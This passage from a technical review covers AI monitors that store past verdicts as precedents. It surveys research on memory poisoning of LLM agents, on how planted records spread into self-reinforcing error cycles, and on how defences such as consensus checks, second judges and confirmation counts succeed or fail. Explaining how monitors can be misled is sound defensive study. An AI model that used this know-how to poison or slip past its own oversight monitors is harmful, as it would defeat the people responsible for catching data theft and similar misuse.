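Other experiments found that stored outputs can make an agent much better. In *Self-Generated In-Context Examples Improve LLM Agents for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2025), Sarukkai, Xie and Fatahalian had GPT-4o-mini practise on a text-based game about household tasks, on database queries, and on a puzzle about combining items. The agent stored whole runs and retrieved similar ones as examples. Its success rate on new tasks rose from 73% to 89% in the household game, from 75% to 79% on database queries, and from 55% to 64% on the puzzle.

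At the end of each practice run, the environment, rather than the agent, determined whether the task was complete, and only successful runs entered the memory. This check is the revise step, which a monitor usually lacks.

Even with a true signal of success, the memory stored some poor decisions, because a run can succeed despite one. Retrieving these runs later sometimes led the agent to fail. Sarukkai and colleagues scored each stored run by how often the agent succeeded on tasks where it retrieved that run, then kept the highest-scoring run for each practice task. This raised the puzzle score to 72%.

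Agents that practised on identical tasks also ended up with different success rates, because small chance differences among the first stored runs influenced later runs. The researchers reduced this effect by growing five memories in parallel and regularly replacing the worst with a copy of the best. With both methods together, success in the household game reached 93%. An operator could grow several monitor memories in the same way, but would need true labels to tell which was best.

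*Dynamic Cheatsheet* (Suzgun, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that works without being told whether its answers are correct. A model solves a problem, judges whether its own solution seems right, and then updates a set of notes for later problems. The most striking result was on the Game of 24, in which the player combines four numbers to make 24. GPT-4o solved 10% of the puzzles with a basic prompt, 19% with better instructions and 99% with the notes.

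Nearly all of that gain came from a short program that tries every combination, which the model wrote early on, saved and kept reusing. The program can check whether an expression equals 24, so this task supplied its own outcome signal. On 250 engineering questions, where running code is less able to confirm an answer, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 53.2% to 51.2% with one version of the notes and to 44.0% with another. GPT-4o-mini gained little overall, which the researchers attribute partly to how few correct solutions it had to store. They also warn that a faulty method can spread through the notes as easily as a good one.

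One of their comparison conditions resembles an unfiltered memory of verdicts. It adds the three most similar past problems to the prompt, with the model's own answers, right or wrong. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did better with these records than with an empty memory on seven of eight benchmarks, and equally well on the other. GPT-4o did better on two, the same on two and worse on four, and its score on the Game of 24 fell from 19% to 6%. Unfiltered records can therefore help one model and harm another on the same problems, so an operator who changes a monitor's model can't assume that earlier results will still hold.

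A noisy filter may be good enough for some kinds of memory. In *ReasoningBank*, Ouyang, Yan and colleagues (2025) studied agents that use websites and fix software bugs. After each task, a language model judges whether the agent succeeded, without seeing the right answer. The system then extracts short lessons from both successes and failures and adds them to memory. On web tasks, the success rate rose from 40.5% to 48.8% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 41.7% to 46.3% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

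On a subset of shopping tasks, the judge was right 72.7% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues also simulated judges with different levels of accuracy by flipping true labels at random. Perfect labels gave the best results, but success rates were similar for judges that were right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time. This is evidence that wrong labels don't always ruin a memory, because lessons from early tasks influenced later runs, which then produced new lessons.

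However, the simulated mistakes were random, and Yao and colleagues found that random mistakes do less damage than mistakes concentrated in similar cases. This objection applies less to the real judge, because its mistakes were presumably not random and its agents still improved.

The content of the memory probably matters more. A lesson is advice about how to do a task, such as checking every page of results before answering. If the judge mistakes a failure for a success, the system may store dubious advice, but the agent still sees how the website responds when it follows that advice. A monitor's memory instead stores the judge's label, and the next decision copies that label.

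The retailer's monitor could store advice too, such as "Check which account owns the destination folder." This would help it distinguish the theft from the nightly upload, which a stored "allow" would not do. The monitor would still have to work out which advice was good, and approving an upload gives it no feedback on whether the decision was right.

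## Planted errors compared with honest mistakes

An attacker can also get a system to store a false record. Security researchers call this poisoning. Retrieval later shows that record to the model whenever a related case comes up. The target may be a collection of documents that a chatbot searches, or an agent's log of its own past work.

A small amount of false text can be enough for an attack to succeed. The survey *From Thinker to Society* (2026) reports success rates of up to 90% for attacks on document collections. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (Lin, Hao and colleagues, 2026) cites an attack on agents that succeeded more than 80% of the time when fewer than one record in a thousand was false. *MemSecBench* (2026) followed planted items through 24 combinations of agent, memory and model. On average, about 84% of the items reached the memory, 76% came up again later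 and 50% ended in harm. Items that failed at the last stage mostly did so because the model saw them but did not act on them.

### From one planted record to many

Suppose the furniture retailer's memory contains a planted record falsely saying that a stranger's storage account belongs to the delivery contractor. The monitor retrieves the record, allows an upload to that account and stores the verdict as a new precedent. This precedent describes a real upload in the monitor's usual wording and gives a plausible rationale. After ten such uploads, deleting the planted record would still leave ten wrong "allow" verdicts in memory, so a full repair also has to trace the verdicts that stemmed from it.

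Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *A-MemGuard*, call this a self-reinforcing error cycle, in which a corrupted outcome becomes a precedent and makes the next attack easier. In their tests of agents with no defence, the rate of successful injection rose steadily with each round of interaction. Liu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting is Not Always Bad*, describe the same loop. If nothing penalises a harmful action, the agent treats it as a success and writes it back to memory. Because the revise step is again missing, an attacker has to plant only the first error, and the monitor makes the later ones itself.

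### How planted errors differ

Attackers usually plant few records, because an attacker who plants many is easier to notice. *ExpGuard* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on three benchmarks and found that only 7% to 16% of the retrieved records were risky. A monitor's own mistakes can be much more common, and they made up roughly a third of the unfiltered memories in the AgentTrust and intrusion-detection experiments.

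Planted errors and honest mistakes both cluster, but they differ in how many correct verdicts surround them. An attacker wants a false record to be retrieved in particular cases, so the record has to resemble those cases. If the monitor handles them well, its memory also holds many correct verdicts on them. A systematic honest mistake leaves few correct verdicts nearby.

A planted record is hard to spot by reading it alone. Wei, Yang and colleagues cite a benchmark in which detectors based on language models missed 66% of planted records. But planted records can leave traces in their metadata, which is where Deshmukh and Das, in *MemShield*, look for coordinated attacks. An honest mistake has no such trace, because it has the same author and format as the correct verdicts around it. *The Misattribution Gap* (2026) points out that poisoning can look like ordinary model failure, so an operator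 who starts from a wrong verdict may not be able to tell which type of error caused it.

Unlike an honest mistake, a planted error usually contradicts what the model would conclude by itself. *When Successful Collaboration Becomes an Attack Surface* (2026) describes agents running on GPT-5.4 nano that worked out a net price of $4,210.78 and rejected another agent's false correction to $4,738.42. When their memory held a record that presented the false correction as a past success, they worked out the right price again but then chose the wrong one.

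An operator can exploit this by having the model answer each case twice, with and without the memory. *SMSR* (2026) tested a check that used the memory-free answer whenever the two differed, and the attack succeeded in only 3.8% of 450 trials. A systematic error would pass this check, because both answers would be wrong in the same way. The check may also discard useful records. The test scenarios concerned one company's internal policies, which the model could know only from the memory, so a true record of a policy would presumably have made the answers differ too.

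In the majority-of-three model, the own-reading error b is low for most planted errors and high for systematic ones. New verdicts therefore tend to dilute a planted error, unless the monitor follows its precedents too closely, but they add to a systematic one.

### Comparing precedents with each other

A-MemGuard is a defence for agents' memories, and a monitor could use the same method. (It is unrelated to *MemGuard* (2026), which attaches a verifier's scores to stored records.) It works as follows:

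1. Retrieve several related records, four in most of the tests.
2. For each record separately, have the model explain what that record implies for the current case, and reduce the explanation to a short chain of facts and relations.
3. Have a judge model read all the chains and write a "consensus plan" based on the most common or most coherent reasoning.
4. Compare each chain with the plan, and drop the records whose chains are inconsistent with it.
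5. Store the rejected chains in a separate memory of "lessons". If the agent's next plan resembles one, the agent must reconsider.

The other three records might imply that the firm uploads only to its own storage account. The fourth chain, which comes from the false record about that account, would then stand out, even though the record itself looks harmless.

Wei, Yang and colleagues offer some evidence that bad reasoning stands out in this way. They extracted relations from harmless and malicious interactions in 17 scenarios, and on average less than 1% of the relations appeared in both. The figure is hard to interpret without a comparison between two sets of harmless interactions, which might also share few exact relations.

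The paper's headline result is a cut of more than 95% in attack success. For the health-record agent, this matches the drop in attack success at the retrieval stage, from 100% to about 2% or less. End-to-end success fell from 100% to between 6% and 36%, depending on the model and search method. The success rate of attacks made through ordinary-looking conversation fell from about 67% to 23–26%. These are large improvements, but many attacks still succeed.

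The defence also lowered accuracy on harmless health-record tasks in three of four set-ups, by as much as 11.7 percentage points, but raised accuracy on general questions in three of four. In one health-record set-up, removing the lessons raised attack success only from 36% to 41%, but lowered accuracy from 64% to 38%. At least in that small test, the lessons seem to have improved accuracy more than security.

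Later tests by other researchers gave mixed results. Liu and colleagues used two newer models, GPT-5.4 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. Chen, Pan and colleagues tried three kinds of attack on three benchmarks. *MemForm* (Pan, Shao and colleagues, 2026) adapted A-MemGuard to a benchmark of five ways to corrupt how an agent forms its memories.

| Test | Attack success with no defence | With A-MemGuard |
|---|---|---|
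| Wei, Yang and colleagues, health records | 100% | 6% to 36% |
| Wei, Yang and colleagues, attacks through conversation | 66% to 67% | 23% to 26% |
| Liu and colleagues, 12 tests | 38% to 100% | 0% to 69% |
| Chen, Pan and colleagues, nine tests | 45% to 72% | 11% to 29% |
| Pan and colleagues, average over five types | 59% | 51% |

Differences in models and attacks account for only part of the range in the third row. With GPT-5.4 mini and the same attack, A-MemGuard cut the attack's success rate from 100% to 12% on one health database but only to 65% on another. Liu and colleagues also found that it gave only partial protection as they planted more records, up to 64. Their paper and *ExpGuard* each propose a rival defence, so the researchers had less reason to make A-MemGuard perform as well as it could.

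False alarms are a bigger obstacle to using the check. According to *MAFIA* (2026), the official version flagged 72% to 81% of the planted records that the search retrieved, but also 41% to 48% of the harmless ones. If one retrieved record in ten were planted, a check with those rates would reduce their share to about one in twenty and throw away nearly half of the harmless records. *The Misattribution Gap* reports that, in a very small test, A-MemGuard detected 7 of 14 attacks and blocked 8 of 10 harmless entries.

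### When the wrong precedents are the consensus

Suppose that a consensus check works perfectly, in the sense that it always keeps the majority and drops the rest. The monitor retrieves five precedents at random from those of the right kind. If a share e of them is wrong, the chance that the wrong ones are in the majority is

10e³(1 − e)² + 5e⁴(1 − e) + e⁵.

If an attacker has planted 5% of the precedents, this happens about once in 860 cases. In all other cases, the check removes any planted records retrieved, so the monitor sees only correct precedents. Without the check, all five precedents would be correct only 77% of the time.

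Now suppose that nobody has attacked the memory, but the monitor misjudges this kind of case and 70% of its precedents are wrong. When most of the five retrieved precedents are wrong, the check removes any correct ones. The check therefore raises the chance that the monitor is left with only wrong precedents from 17% to 84%.

That is worse than it may seem, because models copy unanimous examples much more than nearly unanimous ones, as Liu's same-label experiments showed. The lesson store would add to the damage by recording the reasoning behind each correct precedent as a mistake, so the monitor would have to reconsider whenever it started to reason correctly.

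A real judge model might notice that the majority is wrong, since A-MemGuard lets it choose the most coherent reasoning as well as the most common. But if the judge shares the monitor's misreading, the wrong reasoning will seem coherent. The reasoning chains are also not independent, because the same model writes all of them. And if the search returns only surface twins of the theft, routine uploads that the monitor was right to allow, there is no outlier to find and the consensus favours allowing the theft.

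Pan and colleagues came close to testing a false consensus. In one part of their benchmark, every record was authentic, and the intervention only changed which records the agent kept from a fixed pool, so that the selection favoured the wrong rule. DeepSeek V4 Flash then showed the wrong behaviour in 68.9% of eligible cases, and in 69.9% with A-MemGuard. When the agent could learn from the whole pool, it behaved correctly 96.2% of the time.

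Almost all of A-MemGuard's average improvement on this benchmark came from a different part, where the researchers changed only the order in which the agent processed its experiences. Wrong behaviour fell from 56.8% to 21.4% in that part. The records presumably still supported the right rule, so comparing them could help.

### A memory that already holds sound records

Many attack experiments start with an empty memory, which makes a planted record unusually powerful. In *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026) tested an attack on a memory that already held sound records. Their agent uses health records to answer questions about patients, and all its users share one memory. The attack aimed to make the agent return one patient's data when asked about another.

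With an empty memory, the attack succeeded 62% of the time on GPT-4o-mini and 53% on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. With six legitimate records already stored, only two of them about the targeted patient, those rates fell to 7% and 0%. Planting four records instead of two made no significant difference.

The correct records seem to have worked differently in the two models. With GPT-4o-mini, the false instruction entered the prompt in 27% of trials instead of all of them, because the correct records matched the question more closely. With Llama, the false instruction still entered the prompt almost every time, but the model followed the correct records instead.

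The protection weakened when the agent retrieved more records. On GPT-4o-mini, the attack succeeded 6% of the time with three records per question, 20% with five and 38% with ten. On Llama, the rates were 0%, 13% and 27%. A-MemGuard had the opposite pattern in one health-record set-up, where attack success fell from 42% with two records to 4% with eight. A longer list gives a planted record more chances to appear, but if a check compares the records, the longer list also provides a larger majority that contradicts the planted one.

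Sunil and colleagues suggest that real hospital systems, with millions of records, would be much harder to attack. That may be true on average, but the experiment used one pair of patients, one question and a search that compared spelling instead of meaning. Protection probably depends on how many sound records resemble the targeted case, and even a huge memory may have none for a new patient. The retailer could store a few human-checked precedents about each contractor before the monitor starts adding its own. The monitor's own records would protect it only on the kinds of case it usually gets right.

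The researchers also tested a defence that gave each candidate record a trust score from 0 to 1. The score depended on whether the agent's code looked safe and relevant, whether the text matched known attack patterns, and whether the answer matched the correct answer in the dataset. A deployed monitor would rarely have a correct answer to check against. The system stored only records with high scores and lowered the scores as the records aged.

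With GPT-4o-mini as both agent and guard, the defence rejected all 23 candidates, including the harmless ones, so it kept useful entries out of the memory along with false ones. With Gemini 2.0 Flash in both roles, it accepted 82 of 151 candidates and gave each of them a perfect score of 1.0, though 54 were planted. Pan and colleagues tested this kind of defence on their own benchmark, where it lowered average attack success only from 58.8% to 58.5%.

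Time decay had no effect in either run. The memory was empty in the first, and in the second a simulated search with the usual threshold of 0.5 filtered out none of the 82 records. A longer run would have given the scores time to fall, but age doesn't distinguish true records from false ones. Decay would also have lowered trust in the old, sound records that protected the agent, while each new verdict based on a planted record would have started with a fresh score.

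## Deciding what may enter the memory

Sunil and colleagues used a trust score to decide which records could enter the memory, but it rejected harmless records and admitted planted ones. Deciding whether to admit a verdict requires evidence that it is right, and the monitor that gave the verdict is a poor source of that evidence. Designers have instead used a second model's verdict, a verifier's scores, a count of confirmations, or the eventual outcome.

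### When two judges agree

The simplest safeguard is corroboration, in which a second judge decides the same case and the system stores the verdict only if the two agree. Suppose the retailer's monitor is right 70% of the time, a stronger judge is right 85% of the time, and every verdict is either "allow" or "block". If their errors are independent, both are right in 59.5% of cases (0.70 × 0.85) and both are wrong in 4.5% (0.30 × 0.15). They therefore agree on 64% of cases, and 93% of the agreed verdicts are right.

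Suppose the second judge repeats 40% of the first judge's errors but is still right 85% of the time overall. Both judges are then wrong in 12% of cases and right in 67%. Agreement rises to 79%, but the share of agreed verdicts that are right falls to 85%. An operator who watched only the agreement rate would mistakenly think the gate had improved.

These averages also hide what happens to particular kinds of case. Let b₁ and b₂ be the two judges' own-reading errors on one kind, and suppose that within that kind their errors are independent. The odds that an admitted verdict is wrong are then

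[b₁ / (1 − b₁)] × [b₂ / (1 − b₂)].

If the monitor is wrong on 70% of such cases and the second judge on 20%, the gate cuts the share of stored decisions that are wrong from 70% to 37%. If the second judge is also wrong on 70%, the gate raises that share to 84%. Corroboration therefore has the same weakness as following a majority of precedents. It removes scattered errors but concentrates the systematic ones that both judges share.

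In *AgentTrust*, the monitor judged each case without its memory before the gate compared the verdicts. This way, a stored mistake can't cause another to be stored, even if the gate lets some errors through. If both judges saw the same precedents, they might agree only because both had copied them.

### How often models make the same mistake

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models that both get a multiple-choice question wrong choose the same wrong answer. Among 71 models on one public leaderboard, the average was 60%, compared with 33% if wrong answers were random. Among 349 models on another, it was 42%, compared with about 13%. Models from the same company shared wrong answers more often, as did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. One pair from different companies, with no publicly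 stated connection, gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong.

Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to grade other models. The grading model overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it had made the same mistake. A strong judge that checks a weaker monitor's verdicts would likewise overrate the monitor by approving the errors they share.

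Two judges that are both wrong about a yes-or-no verdict always agree, so the reliability of their agreement depends on how often they are wrong about the same case. One measure of this is the correlation between their errors, which is 0 if the errors are independent. In the example where the second judge repeats 40% of the first one's errors, the correlation is 0.46, which is realistic. *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 judge configurations to check labels for online shopping and found an average correlation of 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between judges from different families. With the accuracies above, 84% of agreed verdicts would be right for judges from the same family and 87% for judges from different families, so using a second judge from another family helps only a little.

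A stronger judge may also be a less independent one. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, built a measure of similarity that corrects for the agreement expected from accuracy alone:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

In the example, the expected agreement is 64% and the observed agreement is 79%, so the similarity is 0.42. The full measure also uses the probability that each model gives to each answer. Across 130 models, the mistakes of more accurate models were more alike, even when the models came from different developers. These models date from early 2025 or earlier, and the trend may have changed since.

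Goel and colleagues also had nine models judge answers without an answer key. All nine gave higher scores to models that resembled them, even after the researchers allowed for accuracy. One large Qwen model judged 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a large Llama model's, although the Llama model did better on the multiple-choice version of the questions (51% against 41%). These are correlations, and the researchers say they have not established a cause.

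For a gate, independence from the monitor can matter more than accuracy. In the example, a second judge that was right only 71% of the time, but whose errors were independent of the monitor's, would produce a memory with as low an error rate as the one produced by the 85% judge that repeats 40% of the monitor's errors. However, it would admit only 58% of verdicts instead of 79%.

Adding more judges helps less than it seems to. If n judges have an average error correlation of ρ, they carry about as much evidence as

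n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

independent ones, a number that can never exceed 1/ρ. *SynthAVE* puts its panel of 21 at about 2.6 independent judges. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports 3.5 for a panel of ten, and found that changing the model family, prompt style or training seed did not eliminate the shared errors. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), all nine judges were right on 290 items and all nine were wrong on 51, when independent errors would have produced less than one such item. If the wrong answers matched, a gate that required all nine to agree would have been right only 85% of the time.

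A cheaper design shows the second judge the monitor's verdict and rationale and asks whether they are sound. This adds another risk because models often prefer their own output. *UDA* (2025) reports that this bias ranged from −38% to +90% across models on one benchmark, where negative values mean that a model underrated its own answers. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) points out that a model may also prefer its own text because the text is better. The retailer can avoid the problem by showing the second judge only the case and the policy.

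### Scores that stay attached

Most gates reduce their evidence to a yes or no and then discard it. *MemGuard* describes a memory for agents that keeps the evidence. After each task, a verifier, which is another language model, reads the record and gives a score from 1 to 5 on each of four questions:

- Did the agent complete the task?
- Does the evidence support the result?
- Were the steps valid?
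- Would the lesson apply to other tasks?

The system rescales the scores from 0 to 1 and averages them into a reward. Four scores of 4 give a reward of 0.75, which falls to 0.69 if one score drops to 3. An item becomes active only if its reward is at least 0.70 and its confidence is at least 0.60. Confidence reflects how far the verifier's labels, scores and rationales agree. In borderline cases, the verifier rereads the record twice, once for supporting evidence and once for risks. The system rejects the remaining items, stores them as warnings, or gives them a provisional status much like the "non-evaluated" mark that Aamodt and Plaza recommended.

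The reward, confidence and label (success, failure or uncertain) stay with the item permanently. They affect how high it ranks in later searches, which of two conflicting items the system keeps, and when the system archives it.

The chance that a harmful item gets past the verifier and into the prompt on a later occasion is

ε × ρ_adm × ρ_inj,

where ε is the chance that the verifier wrongly accepts it, ρ_adm is the chance that it then becomes active despite the other checks, and ρ_inj is the chance that the system retrieves it on that occasion. The researchers audited 800 of the verifier's decisions and found 60 false acceptances. The other checks blocked 38 of these, so ρ_adm was about 37%. Of the 22 that became active, the system later retrieved 18, 12 influenced an action, and six were associated with a failed task. Once a bad item was active, the ranking rarely kept it out of use.

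The researchers also corrupted 30% of the verifier's labels at random. Across two models and four benchmarks, the success rate fell by 2.1 to 6.3 percentage points with *MemGuard*, and by 2.9 to 8.5 points with a filter that used the same verifier once and discarded its scores. *MemGuard* still did better than no memory in all eight combinations, but with one of the models, the filter did slightly worse than no memory on three of the four benchmarks.

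Random corruption is easier to handle than systematic errors, though, and the paper claims no guarantee against the latter. Lasting scores could make systematic errors worse. If the verifier confidently misjudges a kind of case, the wrong items get high rewards, rank higher in searches, and are chosen over correct items that conflict with them.

Replacing the verifier with one from a different model family lowered success by 0.7 to 1.3 points in all eight combinations tested, although it might have been expected to help by making errors less correlated. This may be because agents' tasks leave evidence that any verifier can read, such as error messages and test results. A monitor's verdict on an email leaves much less evidence, so the verifier's independence may matter more there.

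### Counting confirmations

*LiSA* describes a guardrail that learns from mistakes users report. At the end of each day, a stronger model turns that day's reports and corrected labels into general rules, such as one allowing people in confidential roles to share public information. The system counts how many reports support and contradict each rule, and uses the rule only when the counts provide enough evidence for it.

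The share of supporting reports would be a poor test, because a rule with one confirmation and a rule with ten would both score 100%. The system instead treats the rule's true accuracy as unknown, with every value from 0 to 1 equally likely at first. After the reports, the probabilities follow the distribution Beta(1 + s, 1 + c). The rule's confidence is the 5% quantile of that distribution, the value that its true accuracy has a 95% chance of exceeding. For a rule with no contradictions, this is

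0.05^(1/(s + 1)).

A rule with one confirmation scores 0.22, and a rule with ten scores 0.76. The default threshold is 0.55, so a rule needs five confirmations to pass, which give it 0.61. Four give it only 0.549. A rule with one contradiction needs about seven confirmations. If no rule passes and the system has no narrower rule for the case, the guardrail decides without its memory.

The researchers simulated 5 to 10 days of use on three benchmarks about privacy and harmful agent behaviour, then repeated the test with some of the reported labels flipped at random. The table gives the last day's average F1 score, where 1 is perfect and the "allow" and "refuse" verdicts count equally. The online model was Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite.

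| What the guardrail could use | No labels flipped | 10% flipped | 20% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 0.818 | 0.818 | 0.818 |
| AGrail's safety checks | 0.857 | 0.846 | 0.832 |
| Individual corrected cases | 0.891 | 0.878 | 0.863 |
| General rules with no gate | 0.936 | 0.882 | 0.857 |
| *LiSA* | 0.962 | 0.933 | 0.917 |

Rules did better than individual cases when the reports were correct, but were hurt more when some were wrong, because a bad rule affects more cases than a bad precedent, which applies only to similar ones. The gate provided most of the protection against wrong reports. With 20% of the labels flipped, the system scored 0.883 with a gate based on the share of supporting reports and 0.854 without one. With correct labels, removing the gate lowered the score by only 0.003.

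The calculation assumes that each report is independent evidence. If each report has a 20% chance of being wrong, five in a row will all be wrong about once in 3,000 times. But if five employees misunderstand the policy in the same way, their rule passes as easily as a correct one. The researchers acknowledge that real reports may be correlated or systematically wrong, and users are also more likely to report some mistakes than others.

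The way the system starts its counts is another weakness. According to the paper's appendix, a new rule begins with one confirmation for every report from that day whose corrected label matches the rule's, whatever the report was about. Suppose users report 11 mistakes in a day, nine of which should have been refusals. A new rule recommending refusal would start with nine confirmations and two contradictions, enough to pass, even if only one report concerned the rule's subject.

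The confidence formula would be unreliable if the monitor counted its own verdicts as confirmations, because repeating a mistake would raise the confidence. If the monitor wrongly allowed one email containing a customer list and then copied that verdict 19 times, a rule allowing such emails would have 20 confirmations and a confidence of 0.87.

The designers also permit separate thresholds for "allow" and "refuse" rules, although their tests were too short to evaluate this option. Because a mistaken "allow" can leak data, the retailer could raise the threshold for "allow" rules to 0.75, which would take ten confirmations instead of five.

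### Waiting for the outcome

The strongest evidence of whether a verdict was right is what happened afterwards. *SafeCoEvo* (Cheng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a guard checks an agent's actions and a second model, the evolution agent, writes safety lessons after each task. The evolution agent receives the task record and the benchmark's official feedback on whether the outcome was unsafe and whether the agent completed the task.

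The evolution agent is instructed to treat the guard's verdict as fallible evidence. If the guard blocked an action, the evolution agent may not assume that the block was right or that it was excessive. It has to compare the verdict with the official feedback, the original request, the scope of the user's authorisation and the results of the guarded agent's actions. Without verified feedback, it may not add a lesson to the memory. It also needs more than one mistaken verdict before it changes how the system interprets the guard, and at least three separate episodes before it adds a new procedure.

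Suppose the retailer's monitor blocks an email to a new delivery firm, and the logistics manager confirms that the email was legitimate. Under these instructions, the lesson would describe when such emails are acceptable, for example when the recipient appears on the approved supplier list. It could not suggest sending the file by a route that the monitor doesn't check. If nobody followed up on the block, the memory would not change.

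On a stream of 1,024 tasks, a system that learned after each task had unsafe outcomes on 18.0% of tasks and completed 75.2%, compared with 28.4% and 43.8% for a system that never changed. Retraining the guard halfway through, on its past verdicts and the feedback about them, reduced unsafe outcomes further to 14.0%.

The results on new tasks were more mixed. On 200 tasks involving attacks, the lessons reduced unsafe outcomes from 20% to zero and raised completion from 2% to 86.5%. But on 100 ordinary safety tasks, unsafe outcomes rose from 17 to 23 and safe completions fell from 67 to 59, though chance may explain these small differences. Even with accurate feedback on an outcome, the evolution agent can draw the wrong lesson because it still has to work out the cause. Lee and colleagues' agents had the same difficulty.

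Cheng and colleagues did not test the rules about re-examining verdicts separately, and the system also updates prompts, procedures and permissions, not only the memory. The benchmarks also supplied feedback after every task, which a monitor in ordinary use rarely gets. The system is instructed to treat that feedback as true, including any reasoning the evaluator provides, so an evaluator's mistakes would enter the memory unchallenged.

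### What the gates discard

All of these gates are more likely to admit cases that are easy to confirm. Two judges disagree most about ambiguous cases. A rule about a rare kind of case may never get five confirmations, and an action whose outcome nobody investigates produces no feedback. In *MemGuard*, the system rejected 18% of candidate items on command-line tasks but 33% on one of the web benchmarks, where pages are often ambiguous. Yet a monitor needs precedents most for rare and ambiguous cases, because its own judgement is least reliable on them.

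Discarding a precedent also changes which cases the monitor later retrieves. Suppose the two judges disagree about the upload to the stranger's account, so the gate discards it. When a similar theft occurs, the search will again return only routine uploads marked "allow".

However, storing a disputed case with an unreliable label may be worse than leaving it out. If both judges are only guessing, they agree half the time, and half of the verdicts they agree on are wrong.

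The best evidence for keeping disputed cases comes from *LiSA*. Where similar cases have opposite labels, the system writes narrow rules for each side of the boundary. In one group of cases, the guardrail had to decide whether to let someone share that a friend had attended a lecture. The right decision depended on whether the lecture was an ordinary public talk or a fringe event. These rules skip the gate, and the guardrail receives them with their counts of support and contradiction. Removing the narrow rules lowered the score from 0.962 to 0.931, ten times the loss from removing the gate.

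Those labels came from corrected reports rather than the guardrail's own verdicts, and each rule described what separated the two sides. Disputed cases therefore seem worth keeping if someone reliable has settled them and the memory records the fact that decided them. For the upload, that fact is who owns the destination account.

A better use of disagreement is to send the case to a person. In the two-judge example with independent errors, a reviewer would see 36 of every 100 cases. If the reviewer always decided correctly, the memory would keep all 100, and 95.5% of them would be right. With shared errors, the reviewer would see only 21 cases, and 88% of the memory would be right. As judges become more alike, they disagree less often, so the reviewer sees fewer cases and more mistakes enter the memory.

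Few companies could review a third of a monitor's verdicts. The retailer could limit review to the kinds of cases with few human-checked precedents, and store the other disputed cases without a verdict. If a new action closely matched one of these stored cases, the monitor would have no verdict to copy, and the match could trigger a human review.

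## Repairing a memory after errors have spread

Suppose the furniture retailer learns that its monitor let a customer list go to an outsider. The operator deletes that precedent, but by then the mistake has reached a third generation:

1. In March, the monitor allowed the email.
2. In April, another outsider asked for customers' phone numbers. The search returned the March case, and the monitor allowed the email as consistent with earlier practice.
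3. In May, someone else asked for home addresses and delivery dates. The search returned the April case and two sound ones about the delivery contractor, and the monitor allowed that email too.

Deleting the March precedent leaves the April and May precedents in place. The monitor didn't retrieve the March case when it made its May decision, so a list of the verdicts that used the March precedent would include April's but not May's. Repairing the memory fully requires finding mistakes that nobody has complained about.

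### Rules that return after deletion

Deletion is even less reliable when a system also writes general rules from its past cases. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) describes how a bad rule can return, which it calls error reproduction. An agent follows the rule, the record of that run contains the resulting bad actions, and a later summary of the record produces the rule again. This can continue after someone deletes the rule, because the records still contain the bad actions.

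The experiments tested agents built on three open models (Llama 4 Scout, Qwen3-Coder-Next and Gemma 4 31B) on household tasks, online shopping and school science, all simulated in text. In each of ten rounds, an agent attempted 50 training tasks, updated its memory, and then took a test on separate tasks with the memory frozen.

The paper's own design, Anti-Persistence, stores only past runs and their outcomes. For a new task, it either shows the agent some relevant runs or has the model write guidance based on them, and it discards the guidance afterwards. A selector chooses between the two based on what worked on similar tasks. The table gives the success rate after the last round, averaged across all nine combinations of model and benchmark.

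| What the agent kept between tasks | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 40.6% |
| Past runs | 53.5% |
| Rules drawn from past runs | 49.0% |
| Both runs and rules | 49.3% |
| Past runs, with guidance discarded after use | 59.9% |

Stored rules did better than no memory but worse than the runs they came from. Some of Anti-Persistence's advantage may come from its selector, so Wang and colleagues also compared discarding the guidance with storing it for later tasks. Storing it lowered success in all four settings, by 3 to 28 percentage points. The largest drop was for Llama on household tasks, from 54.7% to 26.7%, slightly below the 29.3% achieved with no memory.

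This test shows that keeping the guidance did harm, but that may have been only because old guidance suited new tasks badly. To check whether errors passed from old rules to new ones, the researchers traced which stored rules the agent had in view during each run and which new rules came from that run. They flagged a rule if the agent's success rate was at least 5 points lower on test tasks where it retrieved the rule than on those where it didn't. In most of the six settings, new rules were more likely to be flagged if they came from a run with a flagged rule in view. The largest gap was 55 points.

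Wang and colleagues stress that this association does not establish a cause. An agent may retrieve certain rules mainly on hard tasks, which would make both the parent and the child look bad. The published figures also lack group sizes, and the researchers had not checked them against the underlying logs.

Better maintenance of the rules helped only in some cases. When GPT-5.5 vetted each new rule, a rule-based memory's score on shopping tasks rose from 38.7% to 46.0%. But adding the vetted rules to Anti-Persistence lowered its score from 56.0% to 44.0%. Another system, which deleted the least useful fifth of its eligible rules every two rounds, beat the plain rule memory in only one of six settings, though it also differed from that memory in other ways.

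The chance that a new rule is bad, has a bad ancestor and enters the memory is

q × α × η,

where q is the chance that the runs behind the new rule had a bad rule in view, α is the chance that such runs produce another bad rule, and η is the chance that the system then stores it. If these are 40%, 50% and 60%, the result is 12%. Deleting the old rule does not by itself lower q, because the runs it influenced are still there. The operator would have to exclude those runs or reject the new rule.

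Monitors that turn verdicts into rules could have the same problem. Suppose the retailer's system writes a rule that customer lists may go to any delivery partner who asks by email. The operator deletes the rule, but the memory still contains 20 emails that the monitor allowed because of it. The next time the system summarises recent verdicts, those emails support the same rule again.

Writing a new rule for each case and then discarding it would help a monitor less than it helped the agents, since a monitor usually has no reliable record of which past decisions were right. It would help mainly after someone corrected the verdicts, because no rule based on the old ones would remain.

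### Deleting precedents that disagree with their neighbours

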